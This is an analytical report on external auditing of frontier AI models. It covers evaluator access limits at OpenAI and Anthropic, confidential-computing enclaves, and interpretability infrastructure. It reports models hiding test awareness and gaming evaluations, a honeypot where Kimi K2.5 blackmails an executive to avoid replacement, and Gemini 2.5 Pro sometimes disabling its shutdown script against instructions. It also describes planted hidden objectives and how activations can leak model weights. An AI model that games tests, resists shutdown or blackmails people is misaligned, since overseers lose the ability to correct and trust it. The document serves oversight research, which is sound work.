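Transluce and Apollo have both acknowledged that their access falls short of what the pledge suggested. Transluce wrote before its pilot began that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's terms also fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, in Apollo's view. It quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That scope would make it hard for Apollo to test its first claim for OpenAI's models in general.

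Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, raised two further problems in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By her reading, only two of the four assessors may talk to employees, and none can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list.

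These restrictions also affect interpretability. Assessors can ask for a probe or a set of saved activations only if they know it exists, and an employee would normally learn that from colleagues' conversations. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers a million documents as useless to an auditor as none, and told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all.

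Even when an employee tells Apollo Research something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement. Such disclosure would let readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to look for one.

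OpenAI defends the pilot as a beginning. Its spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company says it bases each assessor's access on what the evaluation needs. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

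Some limits are reasonable because every additional person with access to unreleased models is a security risk, and the assessors also work with OpenAI's competitors. Activations raise the same concern, since the length of a single activation vector reveals the model's width. These risks justify screening staff and keeping data on site, which OpenAI already does, but they don't justify showing an approved assessor on a secure device less than an employee sees.

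Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot is welcome but doesn't fulfil Altman's promise, which seems fair based on the published terms. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting separate commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. OpenAI could still fulfil more of the promise, as Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

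Anthropic made the first pledge, but the first review METR published afterwards involved much less access than the work at OpenAI. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the company's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had begun before Anthropic announced its new terms for independent evaluators.

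Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from any such misalignment. Reviewers who have only the document can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but they can't rerun a test, choose their own transcripts or examine an activation. If Anthropic used interpretability to support a claim, reviewers have to rely on its account of the results.

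Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

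Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Its earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why reviewers can't resolve this from test scores. As Henry recounts, Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. When Anthropic's researchers steered it away from that suspicion, it took the misaligned action 8–9% of the time with some steering vectors, though this was no worse than the previous model's rate of about 11%. An outside reviewer would need permission to change a newer model's activations to repeat the experiment on it.

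Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the draft.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Activations would have helped little with this question, which depends more on how researchers use the models and how fast their work progresses.

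Greater access also brought more redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers of this November assessment have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence, whereas they can follow the reasoning in the October review, which drew on much less evidence.

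### Independence

That trust depends on assessors staying independent of the companies they work in. Chiodo worries that auditors with a badge and a desk will make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects commercial and political interests to influence what companies redact.

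METR's investigators knew that a harsh report on the Hugging Face incident might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. The risk would exist even if assessors had no desks or friends at the company, because a company that grants access voluntarily can refuse it next time.

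Good relations with OpenAI also improved the evidence. After the investigators described gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and the extra visits led them to expand and revise the report considerably. A more distant auditor without legal powers might have had to publish findings based on the first 285 transcripts.

Refusing payment helps, as METR did for its investigation and Transluce has for its pilot. Sending unredacted findings to someone other than the company's managers may help too. Transluce's complete report, including results on internal-only models that it can't publish, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

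Interpretability work may make it harder for assessors to stay independent. They can analyse a transcript with almost any software, but to read activations from a closed model they have to adapt their tools to the company's servers, probably with months of help from its engineers. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. Goodfire comes closest to matching the developers' expertise in interpretability, but it also sells the kind of tools it will use at OpenAI.

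## Proposals for giving auditors secure access to model internals

In 2026, most of OpenAI's outside assessors could see its models' outputs but, judging by the published terms, not the activations that produced them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues had already argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which describes what auditors miss when they see only inputs and outputs. Engineers have since designed ways to let auditors examine a model's internals without giving them its weights.

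### What auditors miss from outside

A language model accepts far more prompts than anyone can try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Ordinary tests easily miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself is little help. Casper and colleagues found that such explanations tend not to match the model's actual reasoning.

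With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for prompts that make the model fail. The gradient estimates which changes to a prompt would most increase the probability of a forbidden answer, so the search can try those first. Auditors can also change the activations directly, which may expose a fault that none of their prompts triggered. Fine-tuning the model on a few harmful examples shows whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

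One of the paper's examples is less convincing. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who tests whether a model panders to its user's politics by training a probe to tell conservative users from liberal ones. They argue that if the probe failed, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample answers. But the probe would nearly always succeed, because a capable model usually keeps track of what its user has said. Success wouldn't prove pandering, so the auditor would still have to steer the model along the probe's direction and see whether its answers changed.

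In mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional algorithm auditor rejected all five of the paper's criticisms of black-box methods. The auditor seems right about many systems. For example, an auditor can check a program that scores loan applications by running a realistic sample of applicants through it and measuring the errors. However, this works only if the program behaves the same way in the test as in real use.

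Anthropic compared different kinds of access in an auditing game published in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and asked four teams, who knew nothing about this, to find the hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

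The game is evidence for giving auditors deeper access in general, but it can't show how much the activations contributed, because the same three teams had both the weights and the data. In Anthropic's later game with natural language autoencoders, searching the data alone worked well. The earlier game also had only four teams, which is too few to rule out differences in skill.

### Models that recognise tests

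Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box results become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the o3 model's written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

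This experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which an ordinary API doesn't allow, but it didn't require access to activations. The argument for giving auditors that access depends on models recognising a test without saying so in their reasoning. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with probes and an activation verbalizer, it found unspoken signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. An auditor who could read only the written reasoning would have missed most of the signs of test awareness.

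Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to fine-tune a model and to see its raw chains of thought, its activations, and versions with fewer safety measures. If the developer steers the model away from suspecting a test, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. Outsiders would get every kind of access that the developer's own evaluators have, unless the developer shows that they don't need it.

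Apollo evaluates models for the major developers, so it has an interest in better access, but Anthropic's figures support its main point. Apollo's claim that training suppresses signals less easily in activations than in outputs is less certain, partly because the encouraging results from Jiang and colleagues came from an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels, each including the one before.

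| Level | Access to the model | Information | Checks it allows | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with raw reasoning, checkpoints, or safety filters turned off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Capability tests, jailbreaks, reading the reasoning for signs of deliberate failure | Minor updates and low-risk models |
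| AL2, grey-box | Token probabilities, some activations, fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Substantial, such as test methods and the error rates of safeguards | Measuring rare answers, training probes, bringing out hidden abilities | Large gains in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Reading and changing all activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and details of training data | Steering, patching, gradient-based attacks, testing safety filters separately | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

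Even token probabilities, which reveal little about a model's workings, can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor with token probabilities can supply the answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get its overall probability from a single pass.

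Researchers define grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count reading some activations and ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list interpretability and fine-tuning under white-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt shared definitions. Until they do, an agreement that lists the permitted operations is safer than one that only specifies "grey-box access".

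### A sealed room for the model

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a way to provide most of this access while keeping the weights secret. The design combines confidential computing, a standard interface for reading the model's internals, and a filter on all data leaving the system.

Confidential computing runs a program in an enclave, a part of the computer that the machine's operator can't see into. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that never leave the chip. It also signs a fingerprint of the software inside, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signing, called attestation, lets outsiders check which software is running before they send it anything.

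With these parts in place, an audit might go like this:

1. The developer and the auditor check the fingerprint. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the tests.
2. The auditor asks the interface for a lie-detection probe's scores at layer 40 on 1,000 answers.
3. The model runs, and the interface reads the activations and calculates the scores inside the enclave.
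4. The filter checks that the result is of a permitted type and size, records the request, and releases 1,000 numbers.

The enclave protects the weights and the tests from whoever runs the machine. The interface keeps the auditor from reading the weights directly, and the filter limits how much the auditor can piece together from many permitted requests. The paper also describes three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, because developers may disagree about who should run the machine.

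According to the paper, the confidential computing is ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the interface. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried out a related design on an open model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes this design as letting auditors capture activations, steer the model, see which experts it uses, and take gradients with respect to its inputs.

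### What activations can leak

A developer has good reason to restrict which activations an auditor can export. Suppose a weight matrix *W* turns an input *x* into an output *y* = *Wx*. An auditor who sees enough pairs of inputs and outputs can put them side by side in two matrices, *X* and *Y*, and solve for the weights:

W = Y X⁻¹

Recovering a square weight matrix *W* from its inputs and outputs in a model with Kimi K2 Thinking's width of 7,168 takes 7,168 independent input-output pairs, or about seven conversations of 1,000 tokens. Rounding would make the result slightly inexact. An auditor who can also write activations can recover *W* more easily by setting one input number to 1 and the rest to 0, so that the output is a column of *W*.

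Readings of the residual stream reveal less about a model's weights than next-token scores do. The model applies attention, normalisation and an MLP between one layer's reading and the next, so no single matrix connects the two. It computes next-token scores from the final activation with one matrix, which makes them riskier to share. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used such outputs to work out a model's width and recover its embedding layer.

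The filter can limit weight theft in the same way as Bau's proposed download limit, because auditors can't reconstruct more data than they take out. The square matrix above fills 103 MB at two bytes per number, and the *X* and *Y* needed to recover it fill 206 MB. Exporting probe scores instead of activations would reduce the risk much further, since a score is one number per token instead of 7,168.

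A size limit can't protect secrets that take up very little space. The model's width is a single number, and a list of which experts processed each token reveals roughly how many experts there are. The developer can hide the width by releasing only scores, but then the auditors must decide what to measure before they have looked at the activations. Steering also creates a risk of misuse because it may overcome a model's refusals.

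### What auditors still have to trust

On 27 August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in an enclave with one H100, on prompts that Google couldn't see. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unused prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. The pilot measured the model's answers, with no reported use of activations.

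Both sides have to approve all the code that runs in the enclave, even though some of it is secret. OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the software, therefore lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. A function that adds two arrays, for example, is safe because it can't send data anywhere. An evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code won't leak the prompts.

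In the pilot, this approach only partly worked. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to accept some Google code that nobody outside the company had inspected. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google on some points that the enclave was supposed to let them verify. Trask and colleagues plan to address these weaknesses in future work.

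Even a perfect confidential computing setup relies on the chip maker keeping its keys secret and not colluding with the cloud provider. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that the technology adds significant protection but has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications.

Auditors also need to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A fingerprint shows that the weights stayed the same during the audit, but not that the developer deploys those weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed results, so that users can check whether they are talking to an audited model. For this check to work, the developer would have to run its public service with attestation too. The paper's prototype ran benchmarks at 2.2 times the normal cost.

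### How much encryption slows the model

Pour Demain tested vLLM-Lens with the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.1 on eight H200s. The enclave came from Tinfoil, which sells this kind of service and published the results. Encryption added 6.7% to the running time of ordinary vLLM and 33.4% to that of vLLM-Lens. McCann-Sayles and Verma give full timings for another model:

| Setup | Without encryption | With encryption | Added time |
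|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM without CUDA graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Encryption slows the traffic between the CPU and the GPU but hardly affects the GPU's own arithmetic. vLLM-Lens has to turn off CUDA graphs, so the CPU sends hundreds of instructions per token over the encrypted link instead of one.

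The percentages understate the total slowdown. Encrypted vLLM-Lens took 4.9 times as long as ordinary unencrypted vLLM. Most of the slowdown came from turning off CUDA graphs, which made the model about 3.5 times slower even without encryption. Tools that build their hooks into the graph, such as IBM's vLLM Hook, should avoid much of the delay.

OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) reports an overhead of 5–7% on a model of the same size. That figure matches the result without hooks, so an audit that reads activations should probably allow for more overhead.

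Other tests found larger losses even without hooks. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that throughput on one H100 fell by 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A paper hosted by the vendor Phala found losses of up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models on Nvidia's newer B300, because the encrypted link had not sped up as much as the GPU. However, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes software and configuration changes that remove most of the loss.

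Some developers would also have to move their models to different chips. As of October 2025, Google's TPUs didn't support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

### Remote, on-site or mutually private

Remote access is the easiest kind of access to offer to many auditors. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and auditors send instructions through an API. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if auditors can run any white-box method without being able to copy the weights. They also describe a scheme in which auditors write their code against a mock model and submit it to run on the real one. However, the developer controls the server and can normally see every test.

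On-site auditors can work more flexibly because they can look at a result, write a new hook and try again, with engineers nearby to help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that some developers may grant deeper access to evaluators who work on site. Nuclear inspection is a well-established precedent, and Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. However, on-site work takes more of everyone's time and may weaken auditors' independence from the company.

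Mutually private schemes also protect the auditors' tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) argues that evaluators' privacy matters as much as the developer's, because without it outsiders can't fully trust the results. A developer that has seen the tests could train on them, even by accident.

These schemes require both sides to approve code before it runs, which suits a fixed benchmark but would slow down an investigation. Tracing the cause of a behavior like Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies takes several steps, and waiting for approval at each one could turn a day's work into weeks. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were already a bigger bottleneck than computing overhead.

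The best arrangement is probably to run secret benchmarks in an enclave and do exploratory work on site. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that academics agree secure infrastructure can support deeper scrutiny, but that developers have put in place less than is possible.

### What the EU code of practice asks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it should meet the AI Act's requirements. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and enough time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

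The code is more specific about access for a company's own evaluators. Apollo Research reports that, under Appendix 3.4, adequate access includes chains of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits (the scores behind the token probabilities). The phrase "as appropriate" is open to wide interpretation.

Experts disagree about which level of access the code requires companies to give outsiders. Charnock and colleagues equate black-box access with best practice, grey-box access with the state of the art, and white-box access with the more innovative methods. Apollo Research wants the EU to clarify, in guidelines under Appendix 3.5, that the state of the art now includes activations and steering. Under the first reading, a company could comply by providing token probabilities and a few activations, but the second would require it to build much of the infrastructure described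 above.

*A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes starting with voluntary pilots and making audits mandatory once they have proved feasible. OpenMined and Pour Demain presented a proposal for a European pilot in Brussels on 16 November 2026, with officials from the EU AI Office on the panel.

### A specification for a trillion-parameter model

The code gives evaluators a minimum amount of time but does not list equipment. The specification below is for a 20-business-day audit of a model with Kimi K2 Thinking's dimensions.

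| Item | What the auditors need | Exists today? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | Two nodes of eight H200s, one for the audited model and one for a comparison model | Yes, for open models |
| Gradients | Four more nodes running training software | Yes, but multi-node enclaves are still planned |
| Storage | 100 TB | Yes |
| Hooks | Reading and changing the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at every layer, plus expert choices | Yes for open models; inside developers for closed ones |
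| Secure interface and output filter | Agreed operations, export limits and a log | Prototype on an open model |
| Checkpoints | Seven, from different stages of training | For prompting, at some developers |
| Baseline models | The previous release, a version without safety training, and one with a planted objective | Partly |
| Staff help | A liaison and a full-time engineer who knows the serving software | By individual agreement |
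| Time | 20 business days after setup is complete | In the EU code, but often less in practice |

Two nodes are enough for serving because auditors send far fewer requests than customers do. By comparison, vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a commercial setup for GLM-5.2 on three nodes of eight B300s, tuned to meet strict speed targets.

Computing gradients takes more memory than a forward pass. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2 TB, and two H200 nodes have 2.26 TB, which leaves little room for the activations that a backward pass requires. Four nodes, with 4.5 TB, can compute gradients and fine-tune a small set of added weights, but full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would take at least 15 nodes.

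Renting the six nodes for four weeks would cost about $150,000 at the H200 price used for Kimi, less than half the value of the API credits that METR's investigators used.

The seven checkpoints and three baseline models fill 20 TB if they are all the same size. Activations from all 61 layers for 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens take up another 8.7 TB. If the developer has no suitable SAE, collecting as many activations as Goodfire did to train one adds 33 TB. The total is about 62 TB. Storage of 100 TB, which leaves room for working files, costs around $1,900 a month.

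OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* states that the company has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. If auditors could also attach hooks to these checkpoints, they could see whether a suspicious feature appeared before or after a particular stage of training.

Baselines help auditors judge whether a result is unusual. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned actions under steering, for example, looked less alarming when compared with the previous model's. Auditors would use the model with a planted objective to test their own methods. Anthropic built one for its auditing game, but a developer would need to make a new one from the model under audit.

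The developer's engineer should have the hooks working before the 20 days begin. Casper and colleagues point out that finding good fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months, so the auditors should start from the developer's settings.

The auditors could spend the first week checking that the hooks return the right activations for the right tokens and looking for the planted objective. They could spend the next two weeks running probes, steering and gradient-based attacks on the audited model, and the last week repeating important results and writing the report. If they can't find the planted objective, they should report any clean result on the audited model as inconclusive.

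## Whether infrastructure is what limits interpretability

Auditing a trillion-parameter model takes a lot of infrastructure, some of which doesn't exist yet for closed models. But bigger experiments always need more machines, so this doesn't prove that infrastructure limits interpretability. A narrower claim to test is that researchers with better infrastructure, but the same methods, people and permissions as today, would do markedly different and more useful work.

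The models that researchers choose to study are evidence about the "different" part. The best evidence about the "more useful" part comes from teams that already had good infrastructure and could find out how useful it was.

### The models researchers studied up to 2024

Before presenting NDIF as a remedy, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research. They dropped surveys, papers from before 2019, and papers that experimented only on closed models, custom models or other architectures, which left 184 papers. For each one, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

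Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more. In 2019–2020, the median open model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude only that engineering barriers "may" be part of the reason, and their caution is justified. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scores about 60% on MMLU and runs on a single GPU. A lack of linked machines therefore doesn't explain why anyone began a project on a much weaker model after that date. The 60.6% also includes papers from earlier in 2023, when good small models were scarcer, so it is hard to tell how many researchers could have used a better model on one GPU.

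Infrastructure is a better explanation for the lack of work on the very largest models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a well-equipped laboratory at about 70 billion parameters. A larger model may need several machines, and researchers then have to make their experiment work with the software that splits the model across them.

The sample ends in 2024, before most of the tools for large models appeared. It also comes from the citations of one review, which probably favours influential methods papers, and these often start with small models. Repeating the survey on papers from 2026 would be a good test of the claim, because the gap should have begun to shrink if software was the main barrier.

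### Behaviour found only in very large models

The gap matters most if large models do things that small ones don't. Read and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team, found a likely example. They put open-weight models into honeypots, scenarios that give a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, which Anthropic designed, an AI agent can blackmail an executive to try to avoid being replaced. The researchers could compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test with runs in which it didn't.

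GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, showed signs of evaluation gaming, or behaving differently because it suspected a test. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, mentioned a possible test in about 25% of runs of the blackmail scenario, but this did not seem to affect its behaviour, as it resorted to blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others. According to the *vLLM-Lens* announcement, Read and colleagues did not find the same phenomena in smaller models.

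Someone who could run only the smaller models would have missed this. But comparing transcripts doesn't require activations, so an ordinary inference server is enough. The vLLM-Lens developers ran GLM 5 on twenty H100s, which would cost about $78 an hour at the rental price used for Gemma Scope.

Size may not be the cause, either, because GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 also differ from smaller models in their training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which awareness of tests grew with model size, but it warns that a probe for awareness may be responding to the format of the prompt. Later flagship models varied widely in how often they recognised a test and adjusted their behaviour. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores from Neo Research, a Singapore evaluation lab, of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for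 DeepSeek V4 Pro. Comparing models of several sizes from one family, with the same training, would be more informative.

The Institute's team did need activations for its next study, in which it tried to suppress GLM-5's awareness of tests by steering, as Anthropic had done with Claude. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated news summary, describes the experiment. The team made steering vectors from pairs of contrasting texts, such as one about an evaluation and one about real use, and added them at every layer. For comparison, it made control vectors from pairs unrelated to testing, such as one text about a woman placing a book on the bottom shelf and another about her placing it on the top shelf.

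The book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector about evaluations did. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually produced blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf stopped it and often made GLM-5 write that it was in an evaluation. A rise in misbehaviour under steering is weak evidence that the model had been hiding something, because an irrelevant vector can also cause one. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real evaluation gaming.

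Infrastructure made this study possible, but the study's main finding was a weakness in the method. A laboratory with unlimited GPUs would have the same trouble interpreting its steering results. But to discover the weakness, outsiders needed a large open model and software that could steer it. Better infrastructure can be useful just by letting people find out sooner that a method is unreliable.

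### A laboratory that already had the infrastructure

Google DeepMind could store petabytes of activations, and its interpretability team could work on Gemini. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, reports that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nothing broke when the team scaled them to frontier models, and new designs reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity.

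The results on practical tasks were disappointing. The team had predicted that a probe built on a few SAE features would handle data unlike its training examples better than an ordinary probe would, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model, known as unlearning. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a given person or place.

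DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority as a result. Nanda and colleagues still saw some use in the technique, but not enough to justify the amount the field was investing in it. They also blame their own way of measuring progress. They had worked to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful, which they could not have learned by adding GPUs. The team did not abandon SAEs altogether, since Gemma Scope 2 came out within weeks of the essay.

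The DeepMind team now tries prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probing before anything more complex. It considers the approach of Lindsey's team at Anthropic fairly similar to its own. In one of DeepMind's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a command-line environment when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. White-box methods took a lot of resources to apply to a model of this size, so the researchers began by reading its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied.

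Both sides can cite this case. The resources needed to look at activations discouraged a well-equipped team from doing so, as we would expect if infrastructure limits interpretability. But the method that needed fewer resources seems to have given the right answer.

The pragmatic approach needs less storage and compute, which Nanda and colleagues consider an advantage for researchers outside the big companies. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better against evaluation awareness than complex methods. However, steering still requires access to change a model's activations while it runs, so this approach reduces the need for storage much more than the need for hooks and permission.

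*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by its results on such tasks. Interpretability methods take extra effort, and if researchers compare them with black-box methods on a metric, the projects that improve the metric will survive, whether or not anyone understands the model better. If this is right, DeepMind's results are weaker evidence against scaling up SAEs than they appear. But the essay gives little support for using more compute, since it argues that natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which take far more compute than SAEs, fail by both standards because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the verbalizer may make up the thoughts it reports.

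Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and they can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time and investment. For now, their experience is the best available test of whether infrastructure makes SAEs useful, and it suggests infrastructure was not the main problem. Infrastructure mattered more for probes. Once DeepMind could read Gemini's activations in bulk, it developed misuse probes that now run in public versions of the model.

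### Small models and weaker interpreters

A shortage of infrastructure would matter less if small models could answer the important questions. Small models are often good enough for basic questions, such as how a model continues a repeated pattern, and other groups can repeat the experiments cheaply. Nanda and colleagues are more doubtful about using them for safety research. They don't count toy models, GPT-2 small or models deliberately trained to have a fault as "robustly useful" settings, because a researcher can easily end up studying a quirk that frontier models don't share. They accept that projects in these settings can be excellent but expect a stronger argument for each one.

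Researchers know how a model with a planted fault is supposed to behave, which they don't know for frontier models. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes training a model to behave differently when it is being evaluated, partly on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering then made the model act as if it were deployed. Because the researchers knew what it was supposed to do in deployment, they could check whether steering had brought out the right behaviour. Nobody can check this for GLM-5, which is why the book vector is such a problem there.

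A planted behaviour may have a simpler internal cause than one that emerges in ordinary training. A sensible plan would be to validate a method on a model with a planted behaviour, then apply it to a large model to see whether the behaviour occurs naturally. Applying the method to the large model still needs infrastructure, but much less than developing it there.

Using a weaker model to interpret a stronger one could also reduce the hardware needed. The stronger model still has to run to produce its activations, so the only saving is on the interpreter, but for NLAs the interpreter takes most of the hardware. By the earlier estimate, a full-size NLA for a trillion-parameter model would need at least 190 H200s. Training a verbalizer and reconstructor as small as those for Gemma 3 27B would take 720 GB of memory, which fits on one node of eight H200s. A second node could run Kimi K2 Thinking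 to supply the activations, for a total of 16 GPUs.

The smaller interpreter would need an extra component to convert activations from one width to the other, and its explanations might be worse. Barez and colleagues observed that explainers tend to work better when they start as copies of the model under study, which suggests there would be some loss of quality. Training interpreters of several sizes on the same activations could measure that loss. If it were small, a full-size NLA would be a poor use of money, and many more groups could afford the method.

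### Permission, skills and habit

For closed models, permission explains the limits on interpretability research better than infrastructure does. A test of this would keep a team and its tools the same and change only what the team is allowed to do. Work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes close to such a test. AISI notes that open weights make some of its transparency research possible. The people who steered GLM-5 could not use the same software on a Claude or GPT model unless its developer agreed.

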